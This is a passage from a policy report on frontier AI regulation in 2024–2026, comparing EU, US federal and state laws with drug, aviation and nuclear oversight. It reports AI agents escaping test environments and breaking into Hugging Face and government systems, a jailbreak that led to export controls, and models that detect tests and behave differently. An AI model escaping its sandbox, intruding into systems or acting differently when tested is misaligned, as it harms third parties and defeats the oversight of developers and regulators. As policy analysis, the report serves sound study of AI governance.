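| Further break-ins by AI agents, September 2026 | Limited harm | White House accord, September 2026 | Weeks | No |

The table leaves out events that prompted no government response, so it cannot show how often each kind of trigger leads to one. Several responses had more than one cause, and American politicians faced elections in November 2026.

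### Europe's early law and its delay

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act 19 months before ChatGPT appeared. Some of the harms the Act covers, such as biased decisions by hiring software, had already happened, but for frontier AI the law was written in anticipation of harm. The law sorts AI systems into four levels of risk, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*. It bans a few uses outright, including social scoring and reading employees' emotions at work.

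The tier below the bans covers high-risk systems, such as software that marks exams, screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan. Their makers must manage risks, keep records, allow for human oversight and show that a system complies before they sell it. In most cases the maker carries out this compliance check, so the Act is much weaker than drug approval.

During the negotiations, legislators added duties for general-purpose models like the one behind ChatGPT. Since August 2025, developers of new models have had to document them. Developers of the most capable models must also test for serious risks, reduce them and report serious incidents.

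The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the technical standards that companies needed to prove compliance were not ready. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay. The European Parliament approved it by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its *AI Act* (2026). The law firm Cooley reports that the change took effect on 27 July, six days before the deadline. The rules will now apply from December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from August 2028 to AI built into products such as medical devices.

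Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the EU has only given itself more time. Legislators had set a deadline without knowing how long the standards would take. But they changed it in about seven months, whereas the first American guidelines on gene splicing took 30 months to revise. They also left the duties for general-purpose models in force, and the EU's AI Office gained its powers to enforce them on 2 August, as planned.

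### The Biden order

President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), issued that October, took much less time to write than the European law. Its main binding rule used a Cold War defence law to make companies tell the government when they were training models above a very large computing threshold. Companies also had to share the results of their safety tests, but the order did not let officials block a model.

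Biden's executive order was also much easier to undo. President Trump revoked it on his first day in office in January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it. But the government kept the testing institute Biden had set up, and later renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed in 2024 to let the institute test their models before release, and those voluntary agreements continued.

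### From California's veto to three state laws

California came close to adopting a stricter law. Its legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, when no AI model had caused a catastrophe. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reports that developers of the most expensive models would have had to submit safety plans to the state's attorney general and be able to switch off models under their control. The attorney general could have held them liable for harm or for imminent threats to public safety.

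Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (California Governor's Office, 2024), he agreed that the state could not "wait for a major catastrophe to occur before taking action". But he wanted rules based on an empirical analysis of where AI was heading, and he objected that the bill covered only large and expensive models. He faced the evidence dilemma, since he accepted the case for acting early but found the available evidence insufficient.

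Newsom then asked a group of experts to study the question, and they published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. Senator Scott Wiener, who had also written SB 1047, had introduced SB 53 as a narrower bill that January, and he expanded it after the report appeared. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* describes SB 53 as an attempt to put the report's recommendations on transparency, incident reporting and whistleblowers into law. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

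California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework, update it every year and report on each new model before releasing it. According to Brookings, they must tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the public is in imminent danger. The law also protects whistleblowers. But it lets each company decide what level of risk is acceptable. According to a California Assembly analysis, an earlier draft of the bill did not "prescribe any particular standards" for these frameworks.

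New York's RAISE Act followed a similar path. The legislature's first version would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of serious harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 only after legislators agreed to drop that ban and bring the bill closer to California's law. From January 2027, developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The penalty for a first violation can reach $1 million.

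Illinois went further in July 2026 with a law that resembles the other two but also makes large frontier developers pay for an independent audit every year from 2028, which no other state requires (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). California took a smaller step towards audits that September, with two new laws under which the state will certify independent AI evaluators and register AI auditors (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

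All three states adopted what Casper and colleagues call process rules, while California and New York dropped the stricter duties that had been in their first bills. The federal government has tried to weaken even these rules. In December 2025, Trump ordered agencies to challenge "onerous" state AI laws and consider withholding money from states that kept them. Lau, Tolentino and colleagues report in *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that governors and legislators from both parties objected, and that many critics doubted he had the legal power to do this.

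### Harms with visible victims

Governments were much more willing to ban something when they could identify the victims. In January 2026, people used Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI, to create huge numbers of nonconsensual sexual images of real people, including children. That month the US Senate unanimously passed the DEFIANCE Act to strengthen protection for victims and sent it to the House (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *January 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

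Congress had already passed a related law, the Take It Down Act, in May 2025. It makes publishing such images a federal crime, whether they are real or made with AI, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a victim's request. Its sponsors had worked with teenage girls whose classmates had made fake nude pictures of them.

The EU banned the tools themselves. Since 2 December 2026, companies may not sell AI systems in the EU that are meant to produce such images, or that can easily do so because they lack adequate safeguards. The Commission's proposal to delay the AI Act, published before the Grok scandal, did not include this ban. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes back start date for high-risk AI rules in surprise deal* reports that negotiators added it in May. The same amendment therefore postponed rules against less visible harms while adding a ban that addressed a harm recently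 in the news.

Harm to children had a similar effect in California. Parents began suing chatbot companies over teenagers' suicides in 2024. In October 2025 the state required companion chatbots to have procedures for users in crisis, and in September 2026 it also required parental controls and outside child-safety audits.

### Claude Mythos and the June order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company would give it only to selected organisations. Nobody had used the model in an attack, but its abilities alarmed officials in an administration that had opposed almost every rule on AI. *May 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau and Frame, 2026) reports that Anthropic briefed senior officials in April. In May, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the government test their unreleased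 models, and the White House drafted an order to make such reviews routine.

The draft order gave the government up to 90 days to examine a model. Trump was due to sign it on 21 May in front of technology executives, but he cancelled the event. According to PBS, he told reporters, "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," and said he did not want to endanger that lead. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, says he had reportedly taken calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders. Trump signed a weaker version on 2 June, without a ceremony.

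Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the review works as follows:

1. Intelligence and security agencies develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks.
2. The head of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
3. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
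4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that they can strengthen the defences of important systems first.

The order's wording gives officials an earlier look at a model than many news reports suggested. Those reports described the 30 days as running up to public release, but trusted partners get the model before the public does. Companies can decline to take part, and the order rules out using it to create any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". It covers only cyberattacks, not other dangers such as biological weapons or loss of control. A law firm's analysis on Mondaq suggests that participation may be almost compulsory in practice, because a company that refuses could attract unwelcome attention from national security officials.

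The administration finished the detailed framework by 3 August, but an official would not say what it contained, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The government reportedly has no plans to publish it (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *August 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). According to news reports, it exempts all open-weight models, however capable. This is a large gap, since developers cannot recall such models. Some secrecy makes sense, because a published test could show attackers what to look for. There seems to be less reason to keep the procedure secret, and outsiders cannot judge whether the reviews work without seeing it.

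### Two models taken offline

Within weeks of ruling out licences, the administration forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. In June Amazon's chief executive reportedly told the Treasury secretary about a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, in Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5. Officials asked Anthropic to withdraw the model and its sibling, Mythos 5. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused, arguing that the weakness was too narrow to justify withdrawing them. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that the government then imposed export controls on both models. Anthropic could not tell in real time which users were foreign, so it cut off public access everywhere.

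The Commerce Department let about 100 American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls completely on 30 June, by which time Anthropic had blocked the jailbreak. Officials had at first demanded a guarantee that nobody could get around the safeguards on any of Anthropic's frontier models, which security experts thought might be impossible. Also in June, the White House persuaded OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 models to customers the government had vetted.

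This was the strictest action any government took against a frontier developer in these years, and it came within days of a near miss. It showed that a government can quickly take a model off the market if the model runs on the developer's own servers. But companies had no published standard to meet. Under a licensing law, they would at least have known in advance what they had to prove. Dean Ball, who had been the main author of Trump's AI plan and was about to join OpenAI, said the requirements "change constantly and are always a secret, even to the administration itself". A legal technology firm sued because the controls had cut off its developers in Canada.

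### Agents that broke into other systems

The next incidents involved AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. On 16 July Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed that an intruder had entered its systems. Five days later OpenAI admitted that the intruder was one of its agents. During a cybersecurity test, the agent had used two of OpenAI's models to escape from an isolated environment and break into several outside systems. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) note in *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that OpenAI had deliberately left safeguards off for the test. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three companies during tests, because a misunderstanding had left the test environment connected to the internet.

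In September it emerged that OpenAI's agents had also entered government websites in the United States and Australia. One had breached an Australian portal for data from Medicare, the public health insurance system, in June, but the government did not learn of it for about three months. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

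These events did some harm, but they frightened people mainly because of what a more capable agent might do. They were therefore partly near misses, like the Morris worm of 1988.

Early rules in California and Europe were already in force and did not prevent the break-ins. California's law, SB 53, might not even have required a report. It counts losing control of a model as a critical safety incident only if somebody dies or is physically injured. A model that deceives its developer can count without an injury, but only if the deception shows a greater risk of catastrophe. Legislators wrote the law with mass casualties in mind, and a stolen password or a breached database falls far short of that. Early rules can miss the first real accidents because legislators have to guess what those accidents will look like.

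Governments reacted quickly, though mostly with statements and investigations. In September, 20 governments and the EU adopted a call for control of frontier models, and a bill for an AI "kill switch" came before Australia's parliament (Buza and Yönt Gökcen, 2026, *Global Digital Policy Roundup*). The US Federal Trade Commission used its existing consumer-protection powers to demand documents on the incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic. On 16 October, three US security and standards agencies published ten voluntary practices for testing agents, such as limiting the agents' network access and keeping monitoring systems out of their reach. *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) also describes a new White House task force, which has 120 days to assess AI's risks and opportunities.

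On 14 September, Trump dismissed the idea that AI would destroy the world as a "hoax". Fifteen days later he signed an accord with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to set up internal controls and oversight teams, hire independent auditors and have a board committee review the results. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the text allows for these steps to become law later. For now the accord has no legal force, although Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* (Eastland) describes the accord as a shift towards outside assessment, which Trump's officials had distrusted. In July 2023, seven companies had promised President Biden outside testing before release, so the main change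 was that Trump now supported the idea.

### The bills before Congress

Members of Congress introduced bills within a week of Hugging Face's disclosure. Senator Mark Warner's bill on testing models before release appeared on 21 July, the day OpenAI admitted responsibility. The AI Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act followed two days later. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to be able to shut down their most powerful systems. The FRONTIER Act would require frontier developers to publish plans for managing severe risks, report incidents and accept outside checks. The commerce secretary could suspend a company's work in response to an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

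Legislators could move this fast because they had proposals ready, as Kingdon's account predicts. The FRONTIER Act came from a 269-page draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had released on 4 June, six weeks before the break-in became public. But by mid-September, none of the other bills split from that draft had reached the House floor, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow". That month Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills.

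Companies tried to shape the law too. In October Anthropic circulated a draft bill that would let the government ask a court to block a model. The court could do so only if the model created a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage. The bill would also have overridden SB 53. Safety campaigners called the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act, and Anthropic said it would reconsider both points. The episode gives some support to the suspicion that companies calling for regulation want to design it themselves.

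Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), 56% of voters in one exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. This is better evidence than an opinion survey about AI, because the respondents had just voted. But the question combined AI with data centres, which many voters oppose because of their electricity and water use.

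By 4 December Congress had three main proposals before it and had enacted none of them, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws:

- Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act relies on disclosure, incident reports and audits, without binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model.
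- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm others through unintended actions. Most of it would take 18 months to start.

The new Democratic majorities may be too small to pass any of these proposals. Democrats will hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats, but most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) notes that Trump has resisted anything that might hold back the industry.

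The incidents may still lead to a federal law. Less than five months have passed since the Hugging Face disclosure. After the Elixir Sulfanilamide deaths, Congress took about eight months to pass the 1938 drug law, and after the Grand Canyon collision it took more than two years to create a new aviation agency.

### What developers did on their own

Developers could act faster than any legislature. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models on 20 September, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The company resumed on 1 October but no longer allowed live internet access during frontier training. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI's own account, gives these dates, although Lau and colleagues date the pause to 25 September. OpenAI also decided not to release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns.

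The pause shows that an incident can change a developer's behaviour within days, but not that self-policing is enough. *The New York Times* reported on 29 September that OpenAI's executives had earlier dismissed employees' warnings about weak oversight of model testing to keep releases on schedule. If that is right, the company had the same information before the incidents but acted only after them, much as the FAA did with near misses over Washington.

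On 30 November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. But Anthropic had disclosed several break-ins by its own models since July, and Amodei had been calling for a slowdown since September.

The delay may have very little effect. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, because Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research and other companies are continuing their work. A single company cannot slow the field much, and companies that coordinate run a legal risk. After Amodei's September essay, Altman promised to match Anthropic's commitments, while Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the essay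 but did not make that promise. Within a week, four subscribers to AI services sued all four companies, alleging that an agreed slowdown would break antitrust law. A government rule could bind every developer at once and remove that legal risk.

### Which triggers moved governments

Governments based most of their lasting rules for frontier developers on forecasts of harm. Europe, California and New York all adopted theirs before AI agents had broken into anyone's systems, whereas medicines were regulated after people had been harmed. But governments acting on forecasts mainly required companies to disclose and manage risks. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill that would have let California hold developers liable, and New York's legislators dropped their proposed ban on releasing dangerous models.

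Seeing what a model could do persuaded people whom forecasts had not. Claude Mythos led an administration that disliked regulation to set up a review of new models within two months, but the review stayed voluntary. The break-ins brought more attention and stronger bills, but by early December they had not led to a binding federal rule. Governments responded most strongly to harm to identifiable people. They imposed outright bans, but only for narrow harms such as sexual images, where a ban cost most companies little and few people would defend the product.

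Who held power seems to have mattered at least as much as the trigger. Officials in Washington, Sacramento, Springfield and Brussels all knew about Mythos and the break-ins. But Illinois required audits in the same month that the White House was negotiating voluntary standards with the companies. The export controls are the main exception, because an administration opposed to licensing used them to take two models away from the public. It already had the legal power to do so without a vote in Congress.

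## How well the comparisons fit AI

Many people who propose rules for AI want to copy an existing regulator. Amodei has pointed to the FAA, and others have pointed to the FDA, the International Atomic Energy Agency or the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American stockbrokers. History can provide only weak evidence for these proposals.

The famous technologies are not a representative sample, and nobody can observe how they would have developed without the rules. Peltzman's comparison of American and British medicines is about as close as anyone has come to doing so. Hindsight also biases the comparisons, because the engineer who warned about passwords in 1973 now looks farsighted, while few people remember the warnings from those years about harms that never happened.

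### What people borrow from nuclear history

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear weapons and nuclear power. She sorted them into four problem areas:

- **Early development.** The physicist Leó Szilárd tried to keep research on nuclear fission secret before anyone had built a bomb, with limited success. Soviet spies later got into the Manhattan Project, so the philosopher Toby Ord doubts that AI developers could rely on secrecy to buy time for safety work at the last moment.
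- **International security.** Dan Hendrycks and colleagues adapt the idea of mutual assured destruction. In their version, rival powers could each sabotage the other's attempt to build superintelligence, which might deter both from trying.
- **International institutions.** Many authors discuss a version of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for AI, but most also stress its limits. Inspectors can weigh uranium, whereas software is easy to hide and copy. Some authors would track advanced chips instead.
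- **Domestic safety rules.** The newest group of works looks at licensing, liability and incident reports, and is fairly optimistic about adapting them.

Critics say AI is too different for these comparisons to help. It is software with countless uses, private companies lead its development, and people disagree about its risks far more than they disagreed about the atomic bomb after Hiroshima. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even when the two cases are not very similar. Nuclear history provides concepts such as deterrence and shows which policies are likely to fail. It also makes bold proposals easier to discuss, because serious people once proposed putting all dangerous nuclear work under international control.

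That is a good defence of the research, but it is less useful to a legislator. The United States put the plan for international control to the United Nations in 1946, and it failed partly because the Soviet Union saw it as a way to preserve American dominance. The precedent therefore shows that a bold plan can be considered, but not that it will work. Copying a particular regulator also requires a close resemblance between AI and the technology it regulates, which Hatz's three uses do not.

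### Matching the rules to the technology

Vermeer took a more practical approach in his 2024 report for RAND. He compared nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, partly because influential people were already proposing to copy their rules. He asked whether each technology was dangerous, whether it had both civilian and military uses, how expensive it was to develop, and whether it depended on physical things that officials could control. He then matched three possible futures for AI to earlier models:

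- If AI is dangerous, expensive and dependent on equipment that officials can monitor, parts of nuclear governance may suit it.
- If AI poses little danger, governments can leave most of the rules to industry and technical bodies, as they did with the internet.
- If AI is dangerous but cheap to develop, trusted scientific bodies should help researchers agree on limits, as they did for genetic engineering. Vermeer warns against the kind of export controls that governments used for encryption.

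However, one AI model can fit both the first and the third description. Training a frontier model takes a lot of money and specialised chips, but anyone can copy the model once its developer releases the weights. The advice for cheap and dangerous AI also looks weak. The limits on gene splicing held partly because biologists needed federal grants, and people who can develop AI cheaply would not depend on a funder in that way.

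Vermeer accepts that a pause works only if people agree about the risk. He notes that many who signed a 2023 call to pause large AI experiments ignored it themselves. He thought a frightening incident might change this, and the break-ins of 2026 partly tested that idea. The heads of several AI companies called for a slowdown that September, but President Trump rejected the idea and China warned against "fearmongering", The Straits Times reported.

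### Six conditions

The histories of medicines, aviation, nuclear power and the internet suggest six conditions that make a technology easier to regulate. The scores below are judgements, and those for the four older technologies are based on the evidence in earlier sections.

| Condition | Medicines | Aviation | Nuclear power | Internet | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard known in advance | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
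| Testable safety standard | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Not yet |
| Traceable cause | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Recoverable first failure | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | So far |
| Few controllable producers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not at first | Partly |
| Time to revise rules | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |

The scores for medicines and aviation reflect present conditions. In 1906 nobody had a reliable way to test a drug, and in 1926 aircraft standards were crude. Regulators helped create some of today's conditions, so a low score does not prove that a technology is impossible to regulate.

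**Hazard known in advance.** One AI hazard is well understood, but others are still forecasts. Amodei recalls in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in 2023 and 2024 his company expected AI to bring risks from biological weapons and from systems acting on their own, but did not know what form those risks would take or how best to test for them. By June 2026 he considered the danger to cybersecurity proven and thought biological risks might soon follow.

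**Testable safety standard.** OpenAI published a plan for federal regulation in June 2026. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) concludes that most of what the plan needs does not exist yet, including measurement methods, threshold definitions and organisations to carry out the assessments.

**Traceable cause.** A developer's logs can show what an AI agent did. But *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) points out that no existing tool can reliably explain why a model produced a given output. An investigator can therefore reconstruct an incident but may not find the fault that led to it.

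The break-ins of 2026 were a recoverable first failure. They did limited harm and exposed weaknesses that the companies could fix. Future failures may be worse. Ortega argues that AI could eventually help cause thousands of deaths within months, through an engineered disease or an attack on the electricity grid.

**Few controllable producers**

David Victor argues in the *Los Angeles Times* that two countries dominate the frontier AI market and a handful of companies could control most of it. But controlling those companies would not mean controlling everyone who uses AI. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect highly capable models to remain widely available.

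*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) found that nearly every major regulation in force or in draft relied on the assumption that AI improves mainly because developers use more data and computing power in the first stage of training. By February 2025, before many of those rules had taken effect, new methods had already undermined that assumption.

On these scores frontier AI looks most like the internet, although hardly anyone who wants new rules proposes that governments treat it the same way. The main difference is that a few companies produce the leading models, which gives governments a point of control they lacked with the early internet. The conditions are not equally important, so adding up the scores would be misleading. If a first failure could be catastrophic, that alone might justify rules that would otherwise be premature.

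### Approval like a new drug's

Under drug-style approval, a developer could not release a model until a regulator accepted its evidence of safety. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) proposes requiring companies to present a safety case earlier, before they begin development.

The AI Now Institute (2024), a research group critical of large technology companies, emphasises that the FDA makes drug companies do research and keep records, because they cannot sell anything otherwise. The companies give the agency large amounts of internal documentation, which it turns into information for the public. Before the FDA existed, outsiders knew little about what drug companies were selling, much as they now know little about AI models. The argument is strong because it addresses the problem Casper and colleagues identified, that companies have little reason to look for evidence against themselves.

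A drug stays the same after approval, but an AI system may not. *Advancing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare Through Meta-Research* (2026), which reports on a workshop about medical AI, notes that developers update and retrain AI systems, and that a system may also behave differently when its surroundings change. The system people use might therefore differ from the one a regulator approved.

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) explains that in Britain and the European Union, a company only has to notify the regulator of a minor change to an approved medicine, but must get approval for a change that could affect its safety. An AI regulator could likewise require new approval when a company substantially retrains a model, but not when it corrects a small error.

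The range of things a model can do is a harder problem. A drug trial tests whether a treatment helps patients with a particular disease enough to justify its side effects. Regulators can apply that approach to AI with a narrow purpose, and *Certified Safe* (2024) notes that the FDA had approved more than 800 medical devices that use AI. A general-purpose model has no single use to test. A regulator could check for a short list of dangers instead, but it would then lose half of what the drug system provides, which is proof that the product works.

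The other objection is that review would delay new models. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* says that models often last only 10 to 15 months, and argues that holding one back could be worse than delaying a treatment for a disease, because a model has so many uses. A six-month review would take up 40–60% of such a model's life. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that Hassabis has proposed a review of up to 30 days, which would take up at most about 7–10%. The comparison with medicine also overlooks that people could keep using older models during the review. They would lose only the improvement, whereas a patient with an otherwise untreatable disease would have no treatment while waiting.

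*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* says that AI approval would be more agile than earlier systems, but the FDA's history gives little reason to expect this, because its officials had much more to fear from approving a bad drug than from being slow. Amodei complains that a drug typically takes seven or eight years to get through the regulatory process, and wants the FDA to accept computer simulations in place of some tests. *Certified Safe* supports approval for frontier models but recommends a good deal of preparation before any government applies it.

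### An aviation agency for AI

Amodei's proposal of June 2026 borrows from the FAA. Outside testers would examine every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. They would look for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The testers could be government officials or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. If they found an unacceptable risk, the government could block the release. Developers would also have to protect their models from theft and report incidents promptly.

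A regulator would have less to do under this design than under drug approval, because nobody has to prove that a model is useful. It would also hardly need an equivalent of the FAA's separate approval of factories, because every copy of a model is identical.

In 2025, Amodei supported only disclosure laws because he thought rules written before the risks were clear might burden companies and still miss the real dangers. He favors acting now because he believes Claude Mythos made the risks clearer by showing what frontier models could do to computer security. Hassan Shahidi of the Flight Safety Foundation, whose industry learned through accidents, gave The Straits Times similar advice: "Do not wait for a catastrophe to build the safety architecture."

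The main obstacle is that AI tests are much less reliable than aircraft tests. Regulators derived the limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours from a long record of accidents, and no such record exists for frontier AI. Good results before release may also be a poor guide to how a system performs in use. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes software for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The software seemed accurate when its maker, Epic, tested it, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and gave doctors far too many false alarms. Unlike aircraft, some AI models can tell a test from real use and may behave differently when tested. People also deliberately look for ways around a model's safeguards.

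Supporters can reply that aviation started in much the same position. Congress required licences in 1926, decades before engineers worked with the one-in-a-billion limit, and the tests improved as investigators learned from crashes. An AI agency could likewise begin with rough tests for hacking, where a mistake would probably be damaging but survivable. That reply doesn't work for dangers so great that nobody could learn from the first mistake. Amodei partly concedes this. He expects that the most powerful systems may resemble nuclear materials more than airplanes, perhaps fairly soon, and that governments would then need stricter measures.

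The computing threshold in his proposal is also a weakness, because it relies on an assumption criticised in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* over a year earlier. This would matter less if Congress let the agency change the threshold.

Aviation regulators also have wider agreement on safety than AI regulators would. Alan Tan, an aviation law professor in Singapore, told The Straits Times that everyone agrees aircraft must be safe, but people disagree about how much priority to give safety in AI. He would like a United Nations agency for AI like the one for aviation, but thinks the United States and China must first agree on safeguards.

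### Inspectors from rival AI companies

Victor wants AI companies to set up a body like INPO, through which nuclear companies inspect one another's plants. In the Los Angeles Times, he writes that regulation can mean either learning about new risks and helping everyone avoid them, or making binding rules and punishing those who break them. INPO does only the first. He thinks the AI body should start with a small group of large American developers and expand later.

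Experts from other companies know what to look for, and managers have less to fear from colleagues than from officials who can fine them. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) quotes NRC chair Ho Nieh as saying that INPO's reviews are "way more intrusive" than anything his own agency does. Victor notes that Amodei's idea of placing evaluators inside companies would do a similar job but lack INPO's independence.

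Nuclear utilities had two advantages that AI companies lack. Most were local monopolies in 1979, so they lost little by showing a visitor how they worked. AI companies compete intensely, and Victor admits that few would lend out their best engineers or risk exposing their secrets. He would instead have the new body hire its own engineers at good salaries. Nuclear companies also believed that one more meltdown would ruin them all, and Victor doubts that AI incidents so far have been frightening enough to create a similar belief.

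Even in the nuclear industry, newcomers are less willing to take part in self-regulation. Every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs to INPO, but Camacho found that only one of the nine companies in a federal programme for new reactors had joined INPO's scheme for suppliers. Another hoped to join soon. Many of these start-ups have never run a plant, so they have not seen how INPO's advice can save money by preventing shutdowns. A similar body for AI would have trouble getting the companies that most needed inspecting to join.

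Companies cooperate with INPO partly because insurers and the NRC put pressure on them, and an AI version would need similar pressure. Governments might also come to rely too much on such a body. Nieh has justified plans to reduce NRC inspections partly by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture, but that culture developed while both the NRC and INPO were inspecting plants.

### Reporting incidents

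Ortega proposes a system that combines features of incident reporting in nuclear power, aviation and biological research. Before releasing a frontier model, a developer would write a "national security case", using evidence to argue that the model is safe enough. An incident would be any event that weakens a claim in that document. Suppose a developer claims that its model cannot help a technically skilled amateur break into a computer system. If such an amateur uses it to do so, the developer would have to report this within 24 hours, even if nobody is harmed. A government agency would investigate and could order every relevant company to fix the weakness.

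This definition covers many near misses that California's law leaves out. But Ortega designed the scheme for publicly released models. OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face happened during a test, so the scheme would have missed the most important incident of the following year. Ortega mentions that companies could write such cases for models they use internally, and the events of 2026 are a good reason to require them.

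The number of reported incidents is also hard to interpret. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied a public database that held 1,200 AI incidents in October 2025. It explains that the number can rise because AI has become more dangerous, because more people are using it, or because journalists are paying more attention. If incidents double while use triples, the database shows twice as many incidents even though the risk per use has fallen by a third.

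California makes companies that test self-driving cars report their collisions and the miles they drive, so regulators can calculate a collision rate. Aviation regulators can do the same with accidents and flights. Nobody publishes a figure like miles or flights for AI agents, though developers could count the tasks their agents carry out, and a law could require them to report the total. Abraham and colleagues suggest that, until then, panels of experts should judge whether a type of harm is rare, spreading or under control, as health officials do when they have incomplete data about an epidemic.

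Of the four designs, incident reporting seems the easiest to adopt early, because nobody has to decide in advance how safe a model must be. But it can't stop a dangerous release, and NASA's reports about Reagan National Airport show that reporting achieves little unless someone has a duty to act on it.

### Who would control the regulator

By July 2026 Amodei, Altman and Hassabis all wanted outsiders to test frontier models before release, and wanted a body that could limit access to the most dangerous ones, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Critics see this agreement as a warning that the largest companies may get a regulator that suits them if they help to design it.

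Hassabis's proposal is modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that polices American brokers, funded by the industry and supervised by a government agency. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy write in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that within three days of his proposal, the press reported that the White House was reviewing a plan based on the same model. Industry money would let such a body pay enough to hire good engineers, but it might also make it reluctant to offend the few companies that fund it. FINRA polices thousands of brokers, so no single firm has as much influence over it as Google or OpenAI could have over an AI equivalent.

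The Los Angeles Times columnist Michael Hiltzik compares the AI companies with Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency tycoon, who asked Congress in 2022 to put his industry under an underfunded agency instead of a stronger and more sceptical one. He makes a similar complaint about OpenAI's plan, which would give the leading role to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The center belongs to an institute whose AI consortium includes almost every company the center would oversee. The Institute for Security and Technology's findings support his complaint. It found that OpenAI's plan was much more detailed about stopping states from making their own rules, which would help the company immediately, than about how to measure a model's safety.

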